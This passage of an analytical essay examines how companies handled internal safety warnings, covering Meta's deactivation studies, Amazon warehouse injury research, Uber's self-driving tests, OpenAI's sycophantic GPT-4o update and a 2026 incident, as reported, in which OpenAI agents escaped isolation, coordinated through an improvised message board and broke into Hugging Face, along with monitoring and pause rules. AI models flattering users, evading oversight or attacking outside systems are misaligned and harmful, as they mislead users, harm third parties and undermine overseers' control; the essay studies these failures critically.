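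With $p = 0.3$, $B = 10$ and $C = 4$, the company is right to decline for now, but it should be willing to spend up to 1.8 on finding out. People will disagree about how to weigh injuries against revenue, but a company that cites weak evidence and then stops investigating needs another reason, such as a cheaper remedy for the same harm.

A manager whose bonus depends on how much time users spend on a product may be right that a proposal is bad. The conflict of interest only means that someone else should check. Such conflicts are also hard to establish because companies rarely disclose individual targets. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers the testimony about Instagram's break reminder, but that testimony does not reveal whose pay depended on the metrics at stake.

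### Project Mercury

In 2020, in a study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen asked some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week. Those who did said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less, according to internal documents obtained by the school districts suing Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result.

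Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, has defended the decision by saying the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", according to Fast Company. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so those who already believed it was bad for them might have reported feeling better for that reason alone.

The documents show that Meta raised much the same objection before the lawsuit, when it stopped the project and blamed the "existing media narrative" about the company. The objection is sound in principle, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, so researchers cannot use a placebo. But Meta could have foreseen that before it commissioned the study, and it could have asked participants beforehand how they expected to feel. If people who expected no benefit had improved as much as everyone else, expectation would have been a poor explanation for the improvement. Meta has not published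 any such analysis.

Some Meta staff disagreed with the objection. One wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison," in a message that Firstpost quotes from the filing. TechSpot reports that others likened Meta's handling of the data to the tobacco industry's efforts to hide the effects of smoking. The first criticism concerns the study's method, and checking it would require details such as the sample size and the choice of comparison group. The tobacco comparison concerns secrecy, so it could be fair even if the study was poor.

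Stone's argument is a good reason not to rely on Mercury's numbers, but a much weaker reason to stop the research, since the usual response to a biased study is to run a better one.

### What larger deactivation experiments found

Meta took part in a better study that autumn. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and an economics journal published the final version in November 2026. Meta researchers worked with unpaid academics, who made the final decisions about the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

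In the experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid adults in the United States to leave Facebook or Instagram before the presidential election. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks, while the control group received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Allcott and colleagues combined the answers into one index and measured the difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's scores vary.

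| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| p-value on its own | below 0.01 | 0.016 |
| After correction for multiple outcomes | below 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Group with the larger effect (exploratory) | people over 35 | women aged 18 to 24 |

These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.060 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a meta-analysis that Allcott and colleagues cite, psychological interventions improved emotional state by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as much. Once the researchers correct for the other outcomes, the Instagram result also misses the significance threshold they had set in advance. But leaving a free app is much easier than completing a course of therapy, and the effects on a few people can be large even when the average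 is small.

The control group partly addresses Stone's objection, because everyone in the experiment gave up the platform for at least a week, so both groups knew they were in a study about quitting. But people who stayed away for six weeks could still expect to feel better than people who went back after one, and Allcott and colleagues accept that knowing about the experiment may have influenced participants' answers. The results point in the same direction as Mercury's, but they don't rule out an effect of expectation in either study.

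They also suggest a way to check Mercury. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a simple comparison of two equal groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people in each. For $d = 0.06$ that is nearly 4,400, or about 8,700 altogether. If Mercury was much smaller and still found clear differences, then either a week away had a larger effect on its participants, or expectation or chance inflated the result. Meta could narrow this down by releasing the sample size and the estimates.

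Short experiments can miss harm as well as exaggerate it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that depression that builds up over years is unlikely to reverse in a few weeks. A person who quits alone also still lives among people who use the platform. A study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), cited by Allcott and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. It used Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and found that Facebook worsened students' mental health. Those students had not read years of bad press about the company, so Stone's explanation does not fit them well. However, Facebook had no news feed then, and the present product may have a quite different effect.

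An earlier experiment also found benefits from quitting Facebook. In 2018, a team that included Allcott and Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American users to study the effects of leaving the site for four weeks, and those who left reported greater life satisfaction, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026). Most went back when the experiment ended.

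Meta can therefore say that it helped with a stronger study than the one it abandoned. But the stronger study was designed mainly to measure political effects, included nobody under 18, and left out the questions about loneliness and social comparison that Mercury had included. More recent disclosures make the abandonment look worse. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes newly unsealed messages in which Meta's researchers complain that its lawyers were resisting long-term studies of young users. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* likewise describes the company as rebuffing internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

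In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst gave a different reason for secrecy, telling a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because outsiders misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. That may be true, but it applies to sound studies as much as to flawed ones. If Meta withheld Mercury for that reason, the flaw in the study's method did not affect the decision.

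It is unclear from accounts of the filing who ended Mercury, so the role of personal incentives is also unclear. Meta had good grounds to doubt the result, but whether it was justified in stopping the investigation depends on what its leaders knew about the election study at the time, which the public evidence doesn't establish.

### Project Soteria and the cost of slowing down

The Amazon dispute concerns the pace of work in the company's warehouses. Most of what outsiders know comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report that the majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee wrote for its chairman, Bernie Sanders. Amazon gave the staff 285 documents but none of the internal messages about its research that they had asked for, so they had to reconstruct several decisions from brief references in later papers.

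Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell to 40% below their 2019 level. Amazon started Project Soteria to find out why. The team examined 42 variables, including customer demand, warnings and the weight workers lifted, for about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. People who processed more items an hour were more likely to get hurt. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning for being slow, and 15 extra hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15% lower chance of a reported injury.

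Amazon had paused its automatic warnings for slow workers in March 2020. Soteria's team recommended keeping the pause while it studied the subject further, and apparently also testing more generous time off at a few sites. Leaders rejected both ideas. According to the team's August 2020 report, they preferred "more granular recommendations" that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. The recorded objection was the effect on productivity and delivery, and the documents Amazon produced contain no complaint from that year about Soteria's methods.

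The team then proposed warning the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon adopted the 3% threshold when it resumed the warnings in October 2020, but later went back to 5%. In its published rebuttal, Amazon says it "never used" Soteria. Amazon may have chosen 3% for some other reason, but the match suggests that the recommendation influenced its choice.

Amazon did test another of Soteria's proposals. For three months in 2021, a warehouse in Washington State moved pickers, who take items from shelves brought to them by robots, to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders (MSDs), which are injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons, fell by half. Output first dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, but it ended the trial above its starting level. A trial of one warehouse over one season can easily mislead, but this one is some evidence that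 the loss of output leaders feared might have been temporary. Amazon says it has introduced some form of job rotation, but the Senate HELP Committee's staff saw no evidence that it came from this trial.

Soteria had weaknesses too. In March 2020 Amazon stopped monitoring work rates, gave workers unlimited unpaid time off and paused warnings, all within a few weeks and at the start of a pandemic, so the effects of these changes are difficult to separate even with a large dataset. Time off may also reduce reports of injuries more than injuries themselves, because a sore worker can recover at home without telling anyone. And when leaders asked for a way to keep productivity high, Soteria's model estimated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without an increase in injuries, provided that Amazon sharply increased the number of warnings, among other changes. The same report had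 found that warnings raised the risk of injury, so a sceptical executive could reasonably have asked for an explanation.

### The later analysis by Core AI

Amazon now relies on a critique produced after 2020. In April 2022 Heather MacDougall, then its vice president for workplace health and safety, asked Core AI, an internal group of economists, engineers and scientists, to audit Soteria. By July Soteria's team was proposing a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new robot arrived at a worker's station, and leaders asked Core AI to analyze the data independently.

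Core AI reported that faster workers had fewer injuries. Those who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that workers with more "frailty", an underlying tendency to get hurt, also worked more slowly. It advised Amazon to cancel the planned trial of longer pauses, and Amazon did.

The difficulty, which Core AI acknowledged, is that it could not follow individual workers over time. Some may have been slow because they were already injured. Suppose that healthy workers suffer two injuries per 1,000 shifts at 250 items an hour and one at 100 items an hour, so that speed doubles their risk. Suppose also that sore workers slow down to 100 and report seven. If half of the slow workers are sore, the slow group's average is

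$$\frac{1 + 7}{2} = 4,$$

which is twice the rate of the fast group. Fast work would look safer although it was more dangerous for every healthy worker. Core AI also lacked data on the rates that managers expected of people, and it conceded that high targets might make workers rush and get hurt.

Soteria's finding about warnings has the same problem in reverse. If a worker in pain slows down, receives a warning and later reports an injury, the warning looks like the cause. Workers who were already hurt could therefore explain both teams' results. A study that followed the same people before and after a change in pace would have done much more to settle the disagreement. Amazon's cancelled trial of longer pauses could have provided part of that evidence.

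A third internal analysis does not resolve the question. In 2022 Amazon's Business Intelligence team found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at one type of robotic warehouse, but little or no correlation at several other types of site. An Amazon witness later criticised the analysis for omitting factors such as how long people had been in the job.

An Amazon spokesperson said that the company did not adopt Soteria because an internal team had found its conclusions invalid, according to the news story in *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. That can explain the 2022 decision about longer pauses, but not the 2020 refusals, which came two years before Core AI's audit. The audit also evaluated only the proposal for longer pauses, not those on discipline and time off, as the Senate HELP Committee's staff point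 out. A Core AI economist did criticise Soteria's claim about the pause in warnings, but in testimony in October 2023.

It is unclear whether a conflict of interest influenced either decision. The documents refer to "leadership" in 2020 without naming anyone, and MacDougall's job was safety. The documents do not show how Amazon assessed her performance.

Amazon has stronger support from a case in Washington State, where the Department of Labor and Industries had issued it four citations over unsafe work. After a yearlong hearing, Judge Stephen Pfeifer ruled for Amazon in July 2024 (Insurance Journal, 2024). He heard testimony that Soteria was flawed. He called the company's safety programmes robust and found no substantial link between high injury rates and specific jobs, according to a summary by the trade association Washington Retail, *Judge clears Amazon in high-profile warehouse safety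 probe* (2024). An appeals board upheld the ruling that October, and the department planned to take the case to a higher court, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024).

This is better evidence than a press statement, because the state's lawyers could question Amazon's witnesses. But Amazon itself describes the ruling as a finding that the department "did not establish" that the pace was hazardous, which does not show that the pace was safe. The case was also about conditions in three warehouses, not about why executives had turned down their researchers.

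### Project Elderwand and the limit on picking

Around 2021 another Amazon team, working on Project Elderwand, studied back injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses. The team concluded that a worker should pick no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift. The average was 2,398, and at some sites people picked more than 3,000. The team proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast and tell them to take a break.

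Elderwand's team was also worried about disruption. It proposed a small preliminary trial to see how the breaks affected operations, and warned that the sample would be "too small to statistically validate the impact on MSD reduction". Amazon now says that the trial "showed that the intervention was ineffective". In the Washington case, an Amazon witness gave a narrower explanation, saying that the software checked people's work in a way that could not enforce the limit.

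If that is right, Amazon learned that a particular tool did not work, but not whether picking fewer items would protect people's backs, because the trial never held workers to the limit. Amazon could have repaired the software or lowered the rates it expected. Instead, it kept an existing program of optional 30-second breaks, although an internal document said the breaks had produced no demonstrated reduction in recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

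Amazon had a better argument available. Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of MSDs by 19.1%. Cutting the average shift from 2,398 picks to 1,940 reduces the number of picks by

$$\frac{2398 - 1940}{2398} = 19.1\%,$$

so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. Yet it also reported that each additional 100 picks raises injury risk by only 0.7% to 0.9%. On that figure, the limit would reduce the risk by 3% or 4%. The two estimates may refer to different injuries, but someone deciding whether to slow down dozens of warehouses should have wanted to know which one to believe. The Senate HELP Committee's report quotes no one at Amazon who raised this.

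### Other remedies and the fall in injuries

Amazon took other steps that count in its favour. It says that software now directs workers to pick and stow items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, reducing the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. It also points to adjustable workstations and better carts. On Core AI's advice, it tested more frequent safety meetings for new employees in 2023 and concluded that they reduced recordable MSDs. But if the strain on the back is proportional to the number of picks, the 5% reduction is about a quarter of what Elderwand's limit would have achieved for the average picker.

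Federal regulators thought more was feasible. In 2023 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recommended fewer repetitions or more rest breaks at several Amazon warehouses. It settled its ergonomics cases against the company in December 2024. The Department of Labor said Amazon would pay $145,000, follow a company-wide ergonomics plan and meet officials twice a year to discuss injury trends and pilot projects. OSHA can still inspect warehouses and act if it believes further feasible measures would reduce the risk. The dispute has continued elsewhere. *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by the Open Society Foundations, an advocacy funder, reports that union members at a New York warehouse obtained a state investigation of safety there in late 2026.

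Amazon's broadest defence is that its recordable injury rate in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries that cost at least a day's work by 75%, while deliveries became faster. The Senate HELP Committee's staff answer that Amazon's warehouses still recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with those of other employers that have more than 1,000 workers. (When the Senate report came out, federal prosecutors were also investigating allegations that the company underreported injuries, which it denies.)

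Neither comparison shows whether Amazon was right to reject its researchers' recommendations. A company with few injuries can still reject a good way to reduce them further. Amazon also attributes its faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to making people work harder. If so, deliveries could speed up while pickers worked at the same pace, and the fall in injuries would be very weak evidence about how working faster affects pickers' safety.

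## Warnings before a launch or a test

Amazon's argument over the pace of warehouse work lasted more than two years, and the warehouses kept running throughout. Staff who object to a launch or a test have much less time. They usually ask the company to wait, to watch more closely or to start smaller, and if nobody has answered by the planned date, the launch goes ahead as if the company had refused. By then, delaying also looks worse than going ahead, because everyone can see a missed deadline, while the harm is still only an estimate.

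### Uber's test cars in 2018

In early 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona, with a human operator in each car to take over if the software failed. Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving division, thought the tests were dangerous. He sent the division's top executives and lawyers an 890-word email. Efrati later made it public in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

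Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". A car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February, he wrote, and the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (Fortune, 2018). Operators had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Miller blamed both the technology and the operators, several of whom he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained. He also thought Uber was slow to learn from its mistakes. It had taken two weeks to properly investigate one near collision, and had ignored a car that drove onto the pavement until he raised it, The Verge Today (2018) reported.

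Miller wanted Uber to put a second operator back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also wanted to shrink the fleet. He believed Uber could remove as many as 85% of its cars without slowing software development, because they were already collecting "more than enough data".

The second idea deserves more attention than it got. If the remaining cars were as dangerous per mile as the rest, cutting the miles driven by 85% would cut the chance of a serious accident on any given day by about 85%. About two cars would have been damaged in February instead of about 14. Uber could have reduced the risk this way without knowing which fault would hurt someone. If Miller was right about the data, Uber would have given up very little by driving less. He may have been wrong, since a self-driving system has most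 to learn from rare situations and encounters more of them the further it drives, but Uber's engineers could have checked.

Miller's manager assured him that someone would look into the issues, but he got no other direct response. Five days after he sent the email, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. According to a police report, the operator had been watching a television talent show. A colleague in the next seat would probably have objected, but nobody can know whether two people would have seen the pedestrian in time.

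Uber could hardly have hired and trained a second operator for every car in the five days between Miller's recommendation and the accident, but it could have parked most of the cars in an afternoon. The fairest description is that Uber had deferred the recommendation as of the day of the accident and kept the cars driving in the meantime.

Afterwards, Uber suspended testing in Tempe and Pittsburgh and conducted a safety review that covered Miller's concerns. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Uber promised to return to the road only after making key safety improvements and getting permission from Pennsylvania's transport department. Uber did not dispute Miller's figures in the statement Corbett quotes.

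### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, some of the experts who tested the new version thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released the update anyway on 24 and 25 April, and within days it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

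OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company failed to catch sycophancy in GPT-4o before release. Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, safety evaluations, and an A/B test on a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

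The update did well in automated tests, and the A/B test suggested that people liked it, but a few testers were uneasy. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI considered whether to hold back the update based only on these subjective impressions, and decided to launch it. It now says that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's mistake is easier to understand than its apology may suggest. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says there are hundreds of signals to check before such a release and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky". If a company checks 200 independent signals and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of good releases will set off at least one, so a company that stopped for every alarm would release very little.

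OpenAI describes its testers' vibe checks as a way to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. When those tests look good but the testers are uneasy, the checks may have caught such a problem, so good test results are a poor reason to overrule the testers.

The favourable A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and it believes this probably amplified the sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings were among the measures in the A/B test too. As a simplified model, suppose the approval an answer receives is

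$$T = u + a,$$

where $u$ is how useful the answer is and $a$ is how much it pleases the user in other ways. Training that raises $a$ by five points and lowers $u$ by two will raise $T$ by three. A test that measures $T$ will then report an improvement, although the answers have become less useful. OpenAI had in part trained the model to do well on the test, and then treated its good result as a reason to launch. (The company thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, and its A/B tests also looked at direct comparisons and patterns of use, but those can reward a flatterer as well.)

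OpenAI also seems to have treated the decision as a choice between launching and not launching. It could have spent a few more days asking the testers what felt wrong, or checked for the sycophancy that its staff had already been discussing. It later promised changes including tests for sycophancy and an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

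In OpenAI's favour, it noticed the problem quickly and could undo most of it. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, and on the Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. A company can reasonably accept a weaker case for launching a product it can withdraw in a day, but withdrawing it doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed, and OpenAI acknowledges that many had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal matters.

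### Monitoring models under test in 2026

The next warning at OpenAI came from two employees, who told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and other organisations. The New York Times revealed the email exchange that September in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

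The reporters saw the emails, so the warning itself is hard to doubt. The claim that OpenAI added no protections in response comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. By their account, the executives replied and declined the recommendation because of the schedule, so "ignored" is not quite the right word.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. These statements do not explain the executives' answer to the two employees.

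OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several later chances to act. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves, and the July tests measured how well they could break into computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
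| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took it offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A further alert about unusual activity | Stopped the tests and, a day later, linked them to Hugging Face |

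The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected, contained and publicly announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI let outside investigators study what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators, from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine how the company had handled the earlier signs, so the table above rests on OpenAI's own account. (In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the attack, for mishandling sensitive information,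 an explanation they dispute, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.)

OpenAI thinks closer monitoring would have made a difference. Since the attack, it has expanded its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. OpenAI's claim strongly supports the two employees, particularly because the company had turned them down. It is not conclusive, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened, and the public does not know exactly what kind of monitoring the employees had asked for.

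OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some protections. OpenAI (2026) explained that it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and a filter that blocks dangerous actions would make them look less capable than they are. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, had also been running its models without their usual safety monitoring when the models hacked three companies during tests. But monitoring software that watches an agent and calls a human doesn't have to interfere with the agent's work, so the need for an accurate measurement is a much better reason to switch off filters than to switch off monitoring.

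The release schedule also doesn't explain the July tests very well. OpenAI says that the model responsible for most of the attack was a research prototype it never intended to release, so that model had no launch date to meet. Delaying a safety test does, however, delay learning whether a model is dangerous.

Other staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme working. The warnings are relevant to how the company treats security in general, but the staff were mainly worried about outsiders stealing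 its technology and did not predict that its models would attack somebody else.

The attack led OpenAI to tighten its controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. But in September OpenAI disclosed that another model had got past the new protections and reached the internet. A review then found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and a few days later it said it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

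### Who could have stopped them

Miller could not take Uber's cars off the road, but he wrote to people who could. OpenAI's testers could say that GPT-4o felt wrong, but their unease did not automatically delay the release. OpenAI does not say who made the final decision. According to 凤凰网, employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while chief executive Sam Altman was not deeply involved. It is not publicly known which executives answered the two employees.

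When the question of whether to stop the test reached OpenAI's incident responders on 27 June, the day of the alert, they advised that the test could continue. They had already found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, and nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that a deadline influenced them. Giving them more power would not have helped, because they did not think there was enough reason to stop the test. This case therefore doesn't fit the explanation that the people who see the danger can't stop a launch and those who can stop it have a deadline to meet.

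At both companies, work continued unless somebody made a convincing case for stopping it. A different default might have changed the outcome. OpenAI has now reversed its default for the most serious alerts about its models' behaviour. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders would have needed proof that the June alert was harmless to let the activity continue, and that proof would have been hard to find. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and it plans to specify who may pause or restart work after an incident. Its internal safety group and a committee of its board review these measures.

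Under the rule, if the monitoring software raises many false alarms, researchers will lose a lot of work to pauses, and the people on call will come under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly. The rule also doesn't cover a warning emailed by an employee who thinks the precautions are inadequate. Miller sent his five days before the accident, and OpenAI's two employees sent theirs months before the attack, but neither warning would have set off an alert. After the death in Tempe, Uber could not resume testing in Pennsylvania without the permission of the state, which had no stake in Uber's schedule.

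### Do we only remember the warnings that came true?

An executive at Uber or OpenAI might object that this account is unfair because staff worry about many things, most launches go well, and reporters look for warnings only after something has gone wrong.

Looking only at failures can make warnings seem more predictive than they were. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 launches and tests, of which ten go badly wrong. Staff gave warnings before eight of those ten, but also before 198 of the 990 that went well. Anyone who investigates the failures will find that the company had a warning in 80% of cases. But for an executive who has just received a warning, the chance of failure is only about 4%, because eight of the 206 warnings came before a failure.

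However, a 4% chance can be well worth acting on. If heeding a warning costs $D$ in delay and always prevents the failure, which would cost $H$, then heeding all 206 is worthwhile when

$$8H > 206D,$$

or when a failure is about 26 times as costly as a delay. A week with most of Uber's cars parked easily passes this test if the failure is somebody's death. A short delay to a chatbot update might not, if the company can withdraw the update within a day and few people are hurt in the meantime. The objection is therefore strongest for GPT-4o, where the testers' unease was also least specific.

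The concern about hindsight is weakest for Uber, because Miller was mostly reporting accidents that had already happened. Anyone in the division could have checked the rate he gave, and it would have been just as alarming if nobody had died in Tempe.

The OpenAI emails are harder to judge because the public has not seen their full text. OpenAI says that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". That explanation is fair for the message board, because the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood its significance. It is less fair to apply it to everything OpenAI knew by 5 July, when its staff had evidence of a serious break-in on its own network during a test of hacking ability. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the company restarted the tests two days later, which seems too soon even without knowing about Hugging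 Face.

Some warnings come before launches that go well, and a few of these become public. In 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so that GPT-4 Omni (the original GPT-4o) could launch in May, according to Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The company reportedly compressed the work into a week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes one employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." No catastrophe is known to have followed. That doesn't show that the rush was sensible, since a risky decision can still turn out well, but it is the kind of case that people forget, according to the objection.

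People also forget the warnings that companies heed. Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, there will be no accident to investigate, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the decision prevented serious harm or the model was safe. OpenAI could test the objection by checking its own records for how often staff asked executives for closer monitoring or more time, how the executives answered, and how each launch or test turned out.

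## What makes a public commitment vague

After a product has done harm, the company usually promises to do better. Some of these promises are precise. For example, anyone with access to the logs could check whether OpenAI's staff keep to its new 30-minute rule for serious alerts. Most promises are harder to check, often because of their wording.

A testable commitment has six parts: an action, an owner, a date, a measure, an outside checker and a consequence for failure. In response to Béjar's survey, for example, Mosseri could have promised that Instagram would add a button for reporting unwanted advances by June 2022, and would cut the share of users aged 13 to 15 who received them in any week from 13% to 8% within a year. An outside firm would have repeated the survey, so people could have learned whether he had succeeded without a leak. If the figure had stayed above 8%, Instagram would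 have blocked all messages from strangers to teenagers.

### How the parts go missing

Companies more often use a vague phrase for part of a commitment than leave that part out, which they rarely do. A company that says it is "exploring" a change has named an activity, but it completes that activity as soon as a few people have discussed the idea. "Over time" takes the place of a date. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators "over time". Because this sets no deadline, no one could ever show it to be false. Companies also tend to write "we" instead of naming who is responsible, which matters most when the people making the promise do not control the budget it depends on.

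"Industry-leading" is a poor measure because it compares a company with its competitors. A company can lead an industry in which everyone does badly, and it can lose the lead without getting worse. The company also usually chooses the comparison, as Amazon does when it measures its large warehouses against those of other big employers.

A company that reports spending $1 billion on safety has not shown whether fewer people got hurt, and it decides for itself which salaries and computers count as safety spending. Spending totals are still more persuasive than commitments without numbers because they give a specific figure.

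An outside evaluator may depend on the company it evaluates. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that Anthropic said in September 2026 it would bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and pay the firm at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source of funding exists yet.

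### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on keeping very advanced AI under human control. The company promised this effort 20% of its computing power over the next four years. It disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites unnamed people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Tech Brew reports that a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at around 1% or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

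This looks like a precise promise, but 20% of a growing quantity can mean very different things. Suppose OpenAI had computing capacity $C$ in the first year and doubled it every year. A fifth of everything it had over the four years would be

$$0.2\,(C + 2C + 4C + 8C) = 3C.$$

If OpenAI's yearly computing capacity started at $C$ and doubled each year, it would total $15C$ over four years. Giving the safety team a fifth of the original capacity every year would provide $0.8C$, or about 5% of that total, while a fifth of the total would be $3C$. A commitment is also vague if it doesn't specify a schedule, because OpenAI could reach $3C$ by giving the team nothing for three years and 37.5% of its capacity in the fourth.

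In May 2024 OpenAI could have replied that it had until the summer of 2027 to keep its promise. Few people would have believed a company that had just disbanded the team, although OpenAI could in principle have given the computing power to other alignment research. A promise of 5% in the first year, with a published figure at the end, would have been less impressive but much harder to evade.

The promise also lacked an effective owner. Sutskever and Leike led the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, but they had to ask others for it. Stating a number still helped, because a report of 1% or 2% was plainly bad news compared with the promised 20%. If OpenAI had promised "substantial resources", its leaders could have argued that 2% of a very large total was substantial.

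### OpenAI's statements after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. Months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT conversations as a possible warning of violence, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the shooting.

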